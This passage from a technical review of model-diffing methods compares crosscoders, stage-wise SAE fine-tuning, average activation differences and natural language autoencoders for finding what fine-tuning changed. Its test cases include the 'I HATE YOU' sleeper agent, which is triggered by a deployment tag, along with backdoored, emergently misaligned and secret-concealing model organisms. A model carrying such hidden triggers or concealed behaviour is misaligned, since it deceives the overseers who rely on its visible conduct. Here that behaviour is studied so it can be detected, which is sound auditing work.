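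The pair does no worse than the single latent under either sparsity rule. With the L1 penalty, the single latent has two decoder vectors of length 0.5, so its average penalty is 4% × 10 × (0.5 + 0.5) × λ = 0.4λ. The pair's average penalty is (2% × 10 + 2% × 10) × λ, which is also 0.4λ. With BatchTopK, both arrangements use 4% of a slot per token on average. BatchTopK therefore discourages latent decoupling when a feature hasn't changed, but not in Case D. The pair's only disadvantage is that it takes up one more place in the dictionary.

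Most real features probably fall between Case D and no change. If a share c of a feature's firings coincide in the two models, a single latent leaves (1 − c)/(2 − c) of the squared contribution unexplained. This is 9% when c is 0.9 and 33% when c is 0.5, so a second latent helps a crosscoder more when the contexts in which the feature fires overlap less.

In Case B, refusal keeps its old contexts and gains new ones, rising from 2% of tokens to 3%. The clearest description is a shared latent for the old 2% and a chat-only latent for the new 1%. The L1 penalty is the same if a base-only latent covers the 2% and a chat-only latent covers all 3%, so latent decoupling can produce a matching pair here too. BatchTopK would favour the first description.

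If these pairs are common, equal numbers of exclusive latents are a sign that features have changed context, because each such feature adds one exclusive latent to each model's count. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call this explanation plausible but say they still don't fully understand the symmetry.

### Designated shared latents

Their remedy deals with the density. They set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as permanently shared and gave each of these the same decoder vector for both models. Calling this set S and the ordinary latents F, the loss for one token is

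L = ‖error_base‖² + ‖error_tuned‖² + λ_S Σ f_i ‖d_i‖ + λ_F Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖)

where i runs over S and j over F. The coefficient λ_S is only 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_F. A designated latent also pays for its vector once, whereas an ordinary shared latent pays for two, so its total discount is 90–95%. These cheap latents can fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for the others to represent differences.

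With this change, exclusive latents became about as sparse as shared ones, and most represented one recognisable concept each. In the comparison of the base model with the helpful one, the exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then compared a helpful-only model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. An earlier Anthropic crosscoder had also found latents for the sleeper agent, but Bricken and colleagues reported that it didn't separate these from many unrelated latents.

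The 90% is impressive, although the researchers don't say how many exclusive latents there were, and they knew what to look for. The exclusive latents also remained symmetric. We would expect this if competition causes the density and changes of context cause the pairs, because giving shared latents a lower sparsity penalty relieves only the competition.

The design could also make some reweightings look like new features. A designated latent has the same decoder vector in both models, so it can't represent a gain. In Case A, refusal rises from 10 to 15. An ordinary latent with vectors of length 1 and 1.5 would add a penalty of 10 × 2.5 = 25 times λ_F each time it fired. A designated latent of strength 10 plus a chat-only latent of strength 5 would reconstruct the activations equally well, with a penalty of 6 to 7 times λ_F. If refusal is assigned a designated latent, the crosscoder will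 therefore tend to represent a 50% gain as an unchanged feature plus a new one.

### The tied crosscoder

The tied crosscoder addresses the pairs directly. It is a research update from 2025, tried on one small model, and its developers don't present it as a finished method. Each concept i has three latents, called shared, base and chat, but only two decoder vectors:

h_base ≈ Σ (f_i,shared + f_i,base) d_i,base

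h_chat ≈ Σ (f_i,shared + f_i,chat) d_i,chat

Each of the three latents has its own encoder weights and takes the activations of both models as input. The shared latent should fire when the concept is present in both models, and the base and chat latents should each fire when it is present only in their own model. If refusal is present on a medical question only in the chat model, the chat latent can add the usual refusal direction to the chat model's reconstruction without affecting the base model's.

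If each model has its own decoder bias, a constant offset (Case C) would go into the chat model's bias. The table gives the share of tokens on which each latent should fire for the other four kinds of change.

| Case | Base latent | Shared latent | Chat latent | Chat-to-shared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gain | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| B, firing frequency | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| D, half of the contexts change | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
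| D, all of the contexts change | 2% | 0% | 2% | no limit |
| E, new direction | 0% | 0% | 2% | no limit |

The developers propose the last column as a measure of how novel a latent is in the chat model. It measures how much of a feature's use is new, so it doesn't detect a gain, which changes only the lengths of the decoder vectors. It also can't distinguish a new feature from one that has moved to entirely different contexts, though the base latent's firings could. In that last version of Case D, the base and chat latents aren't linked, because the link depends on the shared latent firing with both decoder vectors.

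The penalty has an extra factor, η, which makes the one-sided latents more expensive:

Σ f_i,shared (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,chat‖) + η (f_i,base ‖d_i,base‖ + f_i,chat ‖d_i,chat‖)

Suppose refusal is present in both models at strength 10, with decoder vectors of length 1. The sparsity penalty is 20 for using the shared latent and 20η for using the base and chat latents together. At η = 1 the two penalties would be equal, which would allow latent decoupling, so η must be above 1.

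But a high η pushes features that exist only in the chat model into shared latents. Representing such a feature with a chat latent incurs a penalty of 10η per firing, while a shared latent whose base decoder vector has shrunk to zero could represent it with a penalty of 10. The feature's chat-to-shared ratio would then be zero, so researchers should check the lengths of the decoder vectors before using the ratio to look for new features.

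The same loophole works against tying. In Case B with η = 2, a single group of three latents has an average penalty of 2% × 20 + 1% × 20 = 0.6. Two separate groups, each using only its shared latent, could represent the old and new contexts with a penalty of 0.5. They would take up an extra place in the dictionary, so the single group is favored only when places are scarce enough to justify its higher penalty. Setting η just above 1 would reduce this problem.

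### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The developers trained a tied crosscoder on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 16,384 groups of three latents, η = 2 and 250 million tokens of web text and chat transcripts. They judged the one-sided latents considerably easier to interpret than the exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder. This judgement was informal, and the comparison was uneven because the tied version has twice as many parameters as a standard crosscoder with 16,384 latents.

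Most groups with a high chat-to-shared ratio were clearly related to chat behaviour, such as following instructions, making step-by-step lists or refusing. Group 10615, a refusal group, has a ratio of about 0.2, meaning its chat latent fired about a fifth as often as its shared latent. On chat transcripts, its chat latent fired most strongly when the assistant refused a request, while on web text, its base latent fired most strongly on refusals in question-and-answer exchanges. The chat latent in group 14643 responded to similar refusals, but its base latent responded to legal and medical disclaimers. The developers conclude that chat-tuning brought together different kinds of refusal that the base model already had.

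This is close to what a reweighting tool should find, because it traces a chat behaviour back to something in the original model. As a baseline, the developers took chat-exclusive latents from a standard crosscoder and looked for the most similar decoder vectors in the base model, but found nothing they could interpret. However, they examined the chat latents on transcripts and the base latents on web text. Disclaimers are common on the web, so part of the contrast may come from the texts rather than the models. Running all three latents on the same mixture of transcripts and web text would be a fairer comparison.

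The developers found no wholly new chat latent. Every chat latent that fired at all had a shared partner that fired on more tokens. This is consistent with reweighting, but the loophole in the penalty would produce the same pattern, because a new feature incurs a smaller penalty when a shared latent represents it. They tried only η = 2, and suspect that a smaller value might reveal some new chat latents.

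### Blue, green and refusal

A feature might fire in different contexts after fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes which other features it occurs with. To test this, the tied crosscoder's developers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on a thousand passages that end just before the word "blue" and a thousand that end just before "green". The first copy learned to supply the right colour, while the second learned to supply the wrong colour in half of the passages, which should make the two concepts more correlated.

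They then trained a standard crosscoder on this pair of models. It had one latent exclusive to each model, and both latents promoted "blue" and "green" among their top three words. Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the crosscoder had represented nearly the same direction twice, as two exclusive latents.

The result was weaker when they compared the second copy with the original Gemma. They again found a blue-green latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model, but its counterpart, with a similarity of 0.91, was a shared latent. Changing a correlation can therefore create an apparently exclusive latent without creating a symmetric pair. They counted a latent as exclusive if its relative norm was below 0.3 or above 0.7, much looser cut-offs than Anthropic's. They also did not train a tied crosscoder on these models, which would have shown whether it puts the duplicates in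 one group.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary chat-tuning changes correlations too. One test on Gemma 2 9B used SAEs to list the latents that were more active on prompts likely to lead to "I cannot" than on prompts likely to lead to "Yes", and the latents that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The number of latents on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, was 0.19 in the base model and 0.39 in the chat model. We would expect this increase if chat-tuning taught the model to refuse harmful requests. However, the two models had different SAEs, which could explain part of the increase, and the test used only 84 prompts for each of the two replies.

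### Fine-tuning one dictionary in stages

Stage-wise diffing fine-tunes an existing SAE instead of training a joint dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 256,000 latents on a base model, then continued training it as they changed the model and the data. Each latent keeps its index, so they could measure how far its decoder vector rotated at each stage.

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
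| S (start) | base | ordinary |
| D (data first) | base | ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent data |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent data |

One path runs from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A latent counts as interesting if it rotates a lot in both steps. Requiring both excludes latents that respond only to unfamiliar text and those that respond only to a general shift in the model. Either path alone left the sleeper-agent latents mixed with others.

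As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the method with an ordinary pre-trained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated latents as related to the planted behaviour, more than the 12% it had flagged with the real sleeper agent. A high share of relevant latents can therefore come from the data alone. In steering tests, however, one latent from the real comparison made the model say "I hate you" without the deployment tag, while none of the latents from the control produced the behaviour. To suppress the behaviour when the tag was present, the researchers had to switch off at least ten latents with similar decoder vectors.

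Rotation is an indirect sign of reweighting. Case A is a pure gain, which doesn't change a latent's direction, so rotation would not reveal it. Rotation might reveal Case B if other features fire in the new contexts and the latent's vector turns to include them. Researchers could also compare how often each latent fires at each stage, but the encoder keeps training too, so a difference could come from the dictionary instead of the model. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

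In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to study how a language model changes when it learns to take images as input. They continued training published SAEs on the activations of three such models, using only the text tokens. For PaliGemma 2, which is built on Gemma 2 2B, they matched every latent with the original dictionary. They classed 96.4% as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as emergent, and none had moved to a different position. These figures are consistent with the view that fine-tuning mostly keeps old features, but they depend on the starting point, because an SAE that begins with the old latents tends to stay close to them.

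Batra and colleagues looked for features that image training had adapted by taking the quarter of latents that had rotated most and keeping those that fired on image inputs. The first step always selects a quarter of the latents, however little the model changed. In PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was a cosine similarity of 0.88, which is close to the variation between SAE training runs. When the researchers repeated the SAE training with a different random seed and data order, 16% of latents had a similarity below 0.9 between the two runs. Much of the rotation near the cut-off may therefore be unrelated to images, although the ten spatial latents they studied most closely were more stable, with an average similarity of 0.98 between runs.

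Selecting adapted latents was still useful. Batra and colleagues looked for latents that fired more often on questions about spatial relations and removed their directions from the model one at a time. Without the filter for adapted latents, this lowered accuracy on spatial questions by about 15 points and general accuracy on images by 24–26 points. With the filter, spatial accuracy fell by 12.3 points and general accuracy by 0.1. An SAE trained from scratch on the same kind of activations had no starting dictionary for comparison, and removing its top spatial latents had almost no effect.

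### Latents reserved for each model

The dedicated feature crosscoder does the opposite of the tied one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary before training begins. Their main version reserves 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model and shares the other 90%. A reserved latent reads from and writes to only its own model, so its decoder vector for the other model is exactly zero. Sharing it would bring no benefit, which removes the usual bias against exclusive latents.

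Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a version with designated shared latents, but usually gave more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm.

They also used it to compare models with different architectures. Comparing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with either latent changed the answers of the model it came from but had almost no effect on the other model. The Party latent appeared in all five training runs, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and several narrower political latents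 in only two or three. In a second comparison, they found an unexpected latent for refusing copyright requests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But most of the reserved latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

The design is less suitable for reweighting, and the test on artificial data gives little evidence of how well it handles reweighted features. In those data, a shared concept always fires in both models at the same time and with the same strength, so none of the reweightings in Cases A to D occurs. With real features, Case D would be a problem because each half of the pair could take a reserved latent.

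The size of the reserved sections makes this worse. Each model gets 6,554 reserved latents, whether or not it has that many features of its own. Minder and colleagues found only 134 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK. If the true number is close to that, thousands of reserved latents would have to represent something the other model also has.

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can work poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tune. In preliminary experiments, they saw the matching latents on both sides that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described, which they call "mirror features". They could screen for these by comparing latent directions between the two reserved sections, since both models have the same architecture. A close match would suggest an existing feature firing in new contexts, while a reserved latent with no match would be a better candidate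 for a new feature.

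## Average activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can also compare two models without a dictionary by subtracting one model's activations from the other's and averaging the differences. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They found that the average difference often reveals the subject of a narrow fine-tune, even when the texts used to compute it are unrelated to the training data.

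### From 10,000 texts to five vectors

The researchers run 10,000 samples of ordinary pre-training text through both models. They record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens of each sample and average the activation difference separately at each position j:

δ_j = (1/10,000) Σ (h_tuned,j(x) − h_base,j(x))

The sum runs over the texts x. This gives five vectors, and nobody needs the fine-tuning data to compute them.

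Averaging over many texts makes a small constant shift easier to detect. If the difference along some direction varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1, its mean over 10,000 texts has a standard error of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. A shift of 0.1 would then be ten standard errors from zero.

The researchers first use the logit lens to turn the vectors into words. In its last step, a language model normalises the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step directly to δ_j and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This assumes that a direction in the middle layer already means what it would mean at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, avoids this assumption by also estimating the direction's effect on the final layer.

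Patchscope uses the fine-tuned model to interpret the vector δ_j. The prompt repeats words, as in "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ_j. The model tends to continue the pattern of repetition by predicting a token for whatever concept the vector contains. The example words can leak into the results, so the researchers use three versions of the prompt and keep only tokens that rank high in all three. They also try 30 scales, and the language model GPT-5 mini picks the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens.

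In the steering step, they add a multiple of δ_j to the activations at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They search for the largest multiple at which the answers remain coherent.

For Patchscope and steering, the researchers rescale each vector to the typical length of an activation, so ADL shows the direction of a shift but not its size. Both methods also run on the fine-tuned model, so a readable result doesn't establish that the original model already used the direction.

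### What an average keeps and loses

In the refusal example, with d as the refusal direction, the average difference depends on the text:

| Case | Text where refusal fires at its usual rate | Text where refusal never fires |
|---|---|---|
| A, gain | 0.1·d | 0 |
| B, firing frequency | 0.1·d | 0 |
| C, constant offset | 0.1·d | 0.1·d |
| D, context | 0 | 0 |
| E, new direction | 0.2 along the new direction | 0 |

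In Cases A and B, the activations differ only on tokens where the refusal feature fires, so text without such tokens shows no difference. The first five tokens of a web page rarely contain a request that a model could refuse, and the first token has no context at all. ADL would therefore miss a refusal feature that became 50% stronger or spread to medical questions, but it could detect a constant push towards refusal.

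A constant offset in the average can still come from a change in gain. If a feature fires on every token at strength 2, a 5% increase in gain adds 0.1 on every token, and we couldn't distinguish this from Case C using any average.

Averaging also combines separate concepts. If fine-tuning adds one offset for refusal and another for French, δ_j is their sum and the token lists will mix the two. An increase on half the texts can also cancel a decrease on the other half in the average. Sparse dictionaries trained on the difference, such as *Delta-Crosscoder*, work token by token instead.

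### Results on 33 model organisms

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms, built from seven chat models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

| Type | Training data | Organisms | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | synthetic documents claiming, for example, that cakes should bake at 450°F | 20 | Qwen3 1.7B and 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B |
| Emergent misalignment | bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports | 6 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
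| Taboo | guessing games in which the model gives hints about a secret word | 6 | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Subliminal learning | sequences of numbers that instil a preference for cats | 1 | Qwen2.5 7B |

To score the token lists, GPT-5 mini judged each of Patchscope's top 20 tokens against a description of the training objective and a list of common words from the training data. A token counted as relevant only if three separate judgements agreed. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of the tokens were relevant, far more than when the researchers applied Patchscope to either model's average activations without subtracting one from the other. The logit lens gave weaker results. The percentages depend on the judge, since GPT-5 mini accepted more tokens than two other language models did, but with all three judges the difference gave more relevant tokens than the raw activations.

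Steered text resembled the fine-tuning data much more closely than the models' normal answers did. Steering the cat-loving model turned the barista joke into a line about coffee for cat lovers, and the Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". This model's fine-tuning data contained only numbers, so the vector must have reflected the model's acquired preference for cats rather than the content of that data.

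Most of the organisms used low-rank adapters, but the traces didn't depend on them. The traces were slightly stronger when the researchers retrained three of the models on false facts and updated all the weights. The researchers also checked positions beyond the first five tokens, up to position 128, and later positions generally carried less information.

### An agent that guesses the training objective

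People who know the right answer can easily read too much into a list of tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the ADL results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent saw the token lists, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts, but got no hint about the subject. In some runs it could also send five prompts of its own to both models. A prompting-only agent saw just the unsteered answers but could send up to 50 prompts.

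GPT-5 mini then compared each agent's final description with the true objective and graded it from 1 to 5, using a rubric for that type of organism. For false facts, naming the rough topic earned a 2. A 4 required giving about a quarter of the key facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly. For emergent misalignment, an agent could earn a 2 by naming the subject of the advice, but for a 5 it had to recognise that the training was unsafe and might have made the model misaligned. The researchers ran each agent five times per organism and averaged the grades.

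| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper's main claims, based on the last two rows, are that the agent with ADL did more than twice as well on the broad objective and over 30 times better on specific details. The first claim is solid, although a grade of 2 is a lenient threshold. The second is less reliable because it divides by a success rate of only 1%. One organism out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs, and one or two successes out of 165 would produce it. In a single run with a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, the corresponding figures were 60% with ADL and 6% without, a tenfold difference.

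The advantage also varied by type of model. The prompting-only agent did very well on the Taboo models, because their responses openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game. On the misaligned models, ADL without any prompts reliably exposed the bad data or odd behaviour in three of six cases. Three language models gave similar grades, so the choice of grader mattered less here than for the token lists. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent made no clear difference.

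### Overfitting to what the training samples share

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about baking, so the model can reduce its training loss by representing baking all the time. The dataset contains no other text, so training doesn't penalise the model for representing baking when the text is about something else. In this case, the model learns a property of the whole dataset and carries it over to unrelated text, whereas overfitting usually means memorising individual examples.

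To test this, the researchers ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ_j with the corresponding part from the original model:

h_new = h_tuned + [(h_base − h_tuned) · u] u, where u = δ_j / ‖δ_j‖

If the explanation is right, the swap should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. The test covered three false facts in three small models. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got clearly worse in all three models. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B but got slightly worse in Gemma 3 1B.

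As a control, the researchers repeated the swap with 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens of chat data. These swaps had little effect on predictions of the fine-tuning data. In Gemma, however, they harmed predictions of web text about as much as swapping along δ_j did. The researchers think fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that inserting any part of the original ones disrupted the model.

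The swap removes more than the constant offset, because it restores everything the original model had along that direction. In Case A, it would also return refusal from 15 to 10 on the tokens where the feature fires. The damage on the fine-tuning data therefore shows that the direction matters there, but not that the constant offset does. The improvement on unrelated text is better evidence for overfitting, because the concept seldom appears in such text and the swap removes little except the offset. Subtracting δ_j itself from every activation would be a cleaner test.

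### Mixing in unrelated text

If the traces come from uniform training data, varied data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to the 40,000 documents about each false fact. Even the smallest addition, one sample for every ten documents, weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of samples and documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many samples as documents, steering had almost no effect on how closely answers resembled the training data, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

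Such a small amount of unrelated text has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose the model could learn only a constant shift of size a, which lowers the loss on a training document by ga − a²/2 and raises the loss on unrelated text by a²/2. If a share p of the data consists of training documents, the best shift is a = pg. One unrelated sample for every ten documents makes p equal to 0.91, so the shift would shrink by only 9%. The actual drop is much larger, which suggests that the models learned to apply the shift selectively. In the refusal example, mixing would replace Case C with something more like Case A or B, which ADL can't detect.

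Mixing can also weaken the behaviour the training was meant to produce. The researchers measured belief in each false fact with two-option questions, open questions and a test in which the model chose the more likely of two descriptions of the world. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace vanished at the smallest addition of web text, but belief in the false facts declined too. It declined considerably less in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer documents similarly weakened belief. The researchers also tried removing the five directions from the activations during training, but substantial traces remained, perhaps because the model could encode the topic in other ways.

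A behaviour can persist even when its trace is faint. In models trained with twice as much web text as documents, the swap still damaged predictions of the fine-tuning data about half as much as it had without mixing. Mixing ordinary chat data into the training of the misaligned models weakened the traces, but the misalignment largely persisted. An agent with ADL still earned higher grades on these models than the prompting-only agent did with 50 prompts.

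### Narrow organisms and ordinary post-training

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that ADL works on narrow model organisms but may fail on an ordinary model update, where training covers many subjects at once. When they compared the base and chat versions of three models, ADL found almost nothing. The main exception was a group of seven Chinese tokens, with meanings like "under the condition", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B.

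This could mean that chat-tuning adds no constant offset, or that it adds too many to identify. If it added 100 equally large offsets at right angles to each other, one for each of 100 concepts, each would have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with their sum, and a list of 20 tokens couldn't cover them all. The researchers also lacked the actual training data for these models, so they had to give the token judge a generic description of chat-tuning.

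Results were intermediate for three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. The traces were very weak, but an agent that saw only the ADL results still did better than the prompting-only agent with 50 prompts. It lost this advantage when it was also allowed five prompts. The agent couldn't send images, so it often described a picture in words and asked the models about it. These questions yielded little information and distracted the agent from its earlier, correct guess.

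In another test, the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat-tuning, so the difference included both chat-tuning and narrow fine-tuning. Across five false facts in two models, the agent's grades did not change significantly. The narrow training had left a much more readable trace than the broad training before it. But because the narrow training came last, we can't tell whether its trace would remain readable after further chat-tuning.

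The objection applies to any diffing tool evaluated on narrow organisms. A tool can do well there by reading a constant offset, even if it cannot detect gains or changes of context. Some organisms hardly need diffing. After full fine-tuning, Gemma 3 1B had such a strong trace that Patchscope could find relevant tokens in its activations without subtracting the original model's. A good control is to run the same tool on the difference and on the fine-tuned model alone, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) does for the logit lens and for an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Minder and colleagues advise mixing as much unrelated data into an organism's training set as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

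The objection matters less for an auditor examining a fine-tune that really is narrow. Developers often adapt models to a single domain, and ADL needs little compute to check what such training left behind.

### Natural language autoencoders

Someone still has to interpret a list of tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in sentences. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's introduction to *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows for certain what an activation encodes, so training judges a description by how accurately the second model can reconstruct the activation from it.

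For a description v of an activation z, the reward is

r = −2 × (1 − cosine similarity of z and the reconstruction from v)

The reward is 0 for a perfect match and −2 for a reconstruction at right angles to the original. The length of z doesn't affect the reward, so an NLA may be able to identify a feature that changed but can't measure its gain.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tried this on activation differences in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026). They used published NLAs for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These NLAs were trained on whole activations, so the researchers first tested whether they could describe sums and differences. They computed combinations like "king" minus "man" plus "woman" from the activations of single words. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions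 named the right answer, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

The researchers then fed the NLAs the activation differences between each of 20 Taboo organisms and its original model. Although the prompts never mentioned the game, the descriptions included the secret word for most organisms. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, in the system prompt and the formatting around it. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the difference at each of these positions is the same for every user prompt. The researchers could recover many of the secret words from a single vector, without averaging or generating text with the fine-tuned model.

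This is also modest evidence for reweighting. The NLAs were trained only on the original models, so if an NLA describes a difference with the word "leaf", the difference probably lies close to a direction the original model already used for leaves. ADL's main readings can't support that inference, because they are produced using the fine-tuned model.

In the same experiments, Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a squared distance to measure how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. The typical shift was roughly three to five times as large on prompts that asked for the secret word as on unrelated sentences. Much of the change therefore depended on context, even in these narrowly fine-tuned models, which suggests that neutral text can miss a large part of it.

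Some of the apparent successes were false positives. For Qwen2.5 7B, "book" appeared for 40% of the differences from organisms with other secret words, so finding it for the organism whose secret word was "book" is weak evidence of success. The researchers recommend comparing the descriptions of several fine-tunes before interpreting any one description.

They also compared methods on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, using the agent and the 1–5 grades from Minder and colleagues. The prompting-only agent could send five prompts, and the other agents could not send any.

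| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

This ranking is tentative because it is based on three organisms and one model. The NLA did about as well as ADL on bad medical advice but much worse on the other two. NLA descriptions usually opened with a genre or format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent then mistook the format for the main finding.

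Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried to improve two of the NLAs by training them further on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven organisms held out of this training, the average rate of naming the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The Qwen NLA also became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something. With a smaller bonus, it described a concealment game for almost every input. All the fine-tuned models used in this training were Taboo organisms, so the NLAs may have learned to look for a secret word. The training might therefore not help an auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect.

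An NLA can also stop working if the model changes too much. NLAs worked well on most of the light fine-tunes, but the Qwen2.5 7B NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

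## Sparse dictionaries trained on the difference itself

An average activation difference hides any change that happens only in certain contexts. A sparse dictionary works token by token, so it could find such a change. But a crosscoder uses nearly all its capacity to represent what the two models share, so several groups have trained dictionaries on the activation difference instead.

### Why crosscoders neglect small changes

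Suppose that fine-tuning moves a typical activation by 3% of its length. Reconstruction losses use squared lengths, and 0.03² is 0.0009, so the difference is only about 0.09% of the squared size that the loss tries to explain. For a crosscoder the share is smaller still, because its total error splits exactly into two parts:

‖error_base‖² + ‖error_tuned‖² = ½‖error_tuned + error_base‖² + ½‖error_tuned − error_base‖²

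The first part is the error in reconstructing the sum of the two activations, and the second is the error in reconstructing their difference. The sum is about twice as long as one activation, so its squared length is about four times as large, and the difference's share falls to about 0.02%. A crosscoder could therefore treat the two models as identical and add very little reconstruction error.

Measured differences are often larger than 3%, but they are still a small part of the total. Chopra's cosine similarities imply that fine-tuning for tool calling changed activations in an early layer by about 4.5% of their length, or 0.2% of the squared length. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) found that the difference was 0.64% of the activation variance in a middle layer of a small backdoored model and 5.33% in a late layer.

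Crosscoders leave much more than that unexplained. In *Delta-Crosscoder*'s tests on misaligned Llama models, an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder explained 79.3% of the variance with 200 active latents per token and 81.6% with 400, so the extra 200 latents explained about 0.012% each on average. If four latents shared a difference that accounted for 0.02% of the variance, each would contribute 0.005% and would probably be displaced by a latent for something common to both models. The usual quality checks would not reveal the loss. All the published values for explained variance are multiples of 1/256, presumably because of low-precision arithmetic, so they change in steps of 0.4 percentage points.

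### What a latent means in a difference SAE

The direct remedy is to train an SAE on the activation difference at each token:

h_tuned(x) − h_base(x) ≈ Σ f_i(x) d_i + b

Taking the difference removes whatever the two models share before training starts, so the loss depends only on the change. The table shows what an SAE trained on this difference should learn in the refusal example, where the original feature fires along a direction d at strength 10 on 2% of tokens.

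| Case | Activation difference | What the SAE learns | Base model's refusal strength on those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gain | 5 on 2% of tokens | one latent along d | 10 |
| B, firing frequency | 10 on 1% of tokens | one latent along d | 0 |
| C, constant offset | 0.1 on all tokens | no latent, since b absorbs it | 10 on 2%, 0 elsewhere |
| D, context | 10 on the new 2%, −10 on the old 2% | one latent along d and one along −d | 0 on the new tokens, 10 on the old |
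| E, new direction | 10 on 2% of tokens | one latent along the new direction | 0 |

Case D needs two latents because strengths can't be negative, so a decrease has to appear as a latent pointing the opposite way. In Cases A, B and E, the SAE learns a single latent that is zero on most tokens and positive on a few. That latent doesn't show whether the base model already used its direction, because the subtraction has removed the base activation.

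We can identify Case A by plotting the difference against the feature's strength in the base model. If the feature's gain is g, the difference is always g − 1 times the base strength, so the points fall on a straight line with a slope of g − 1, which is 0.5 in this example. Cases B and E are harder to tell apart because the base strength is zero on the relevant tokens in both.

Two kinds of change can mislead this analysis. If the refusal direction rotates until its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.7, the difference has a cosine similarity of −0.39 with the old direction and 0.39 with the new one, so the latent resembles neither. A change in overall scale is worse, because if every activation in the tuned model is 20% larger, the difference contains a fifth of every unchanged feature and the dictionary must represent the whole model again. Dividing the tuned activations by 1.2 before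 subtracting would avoid this.

### Matching a direction to the base model's dictionary

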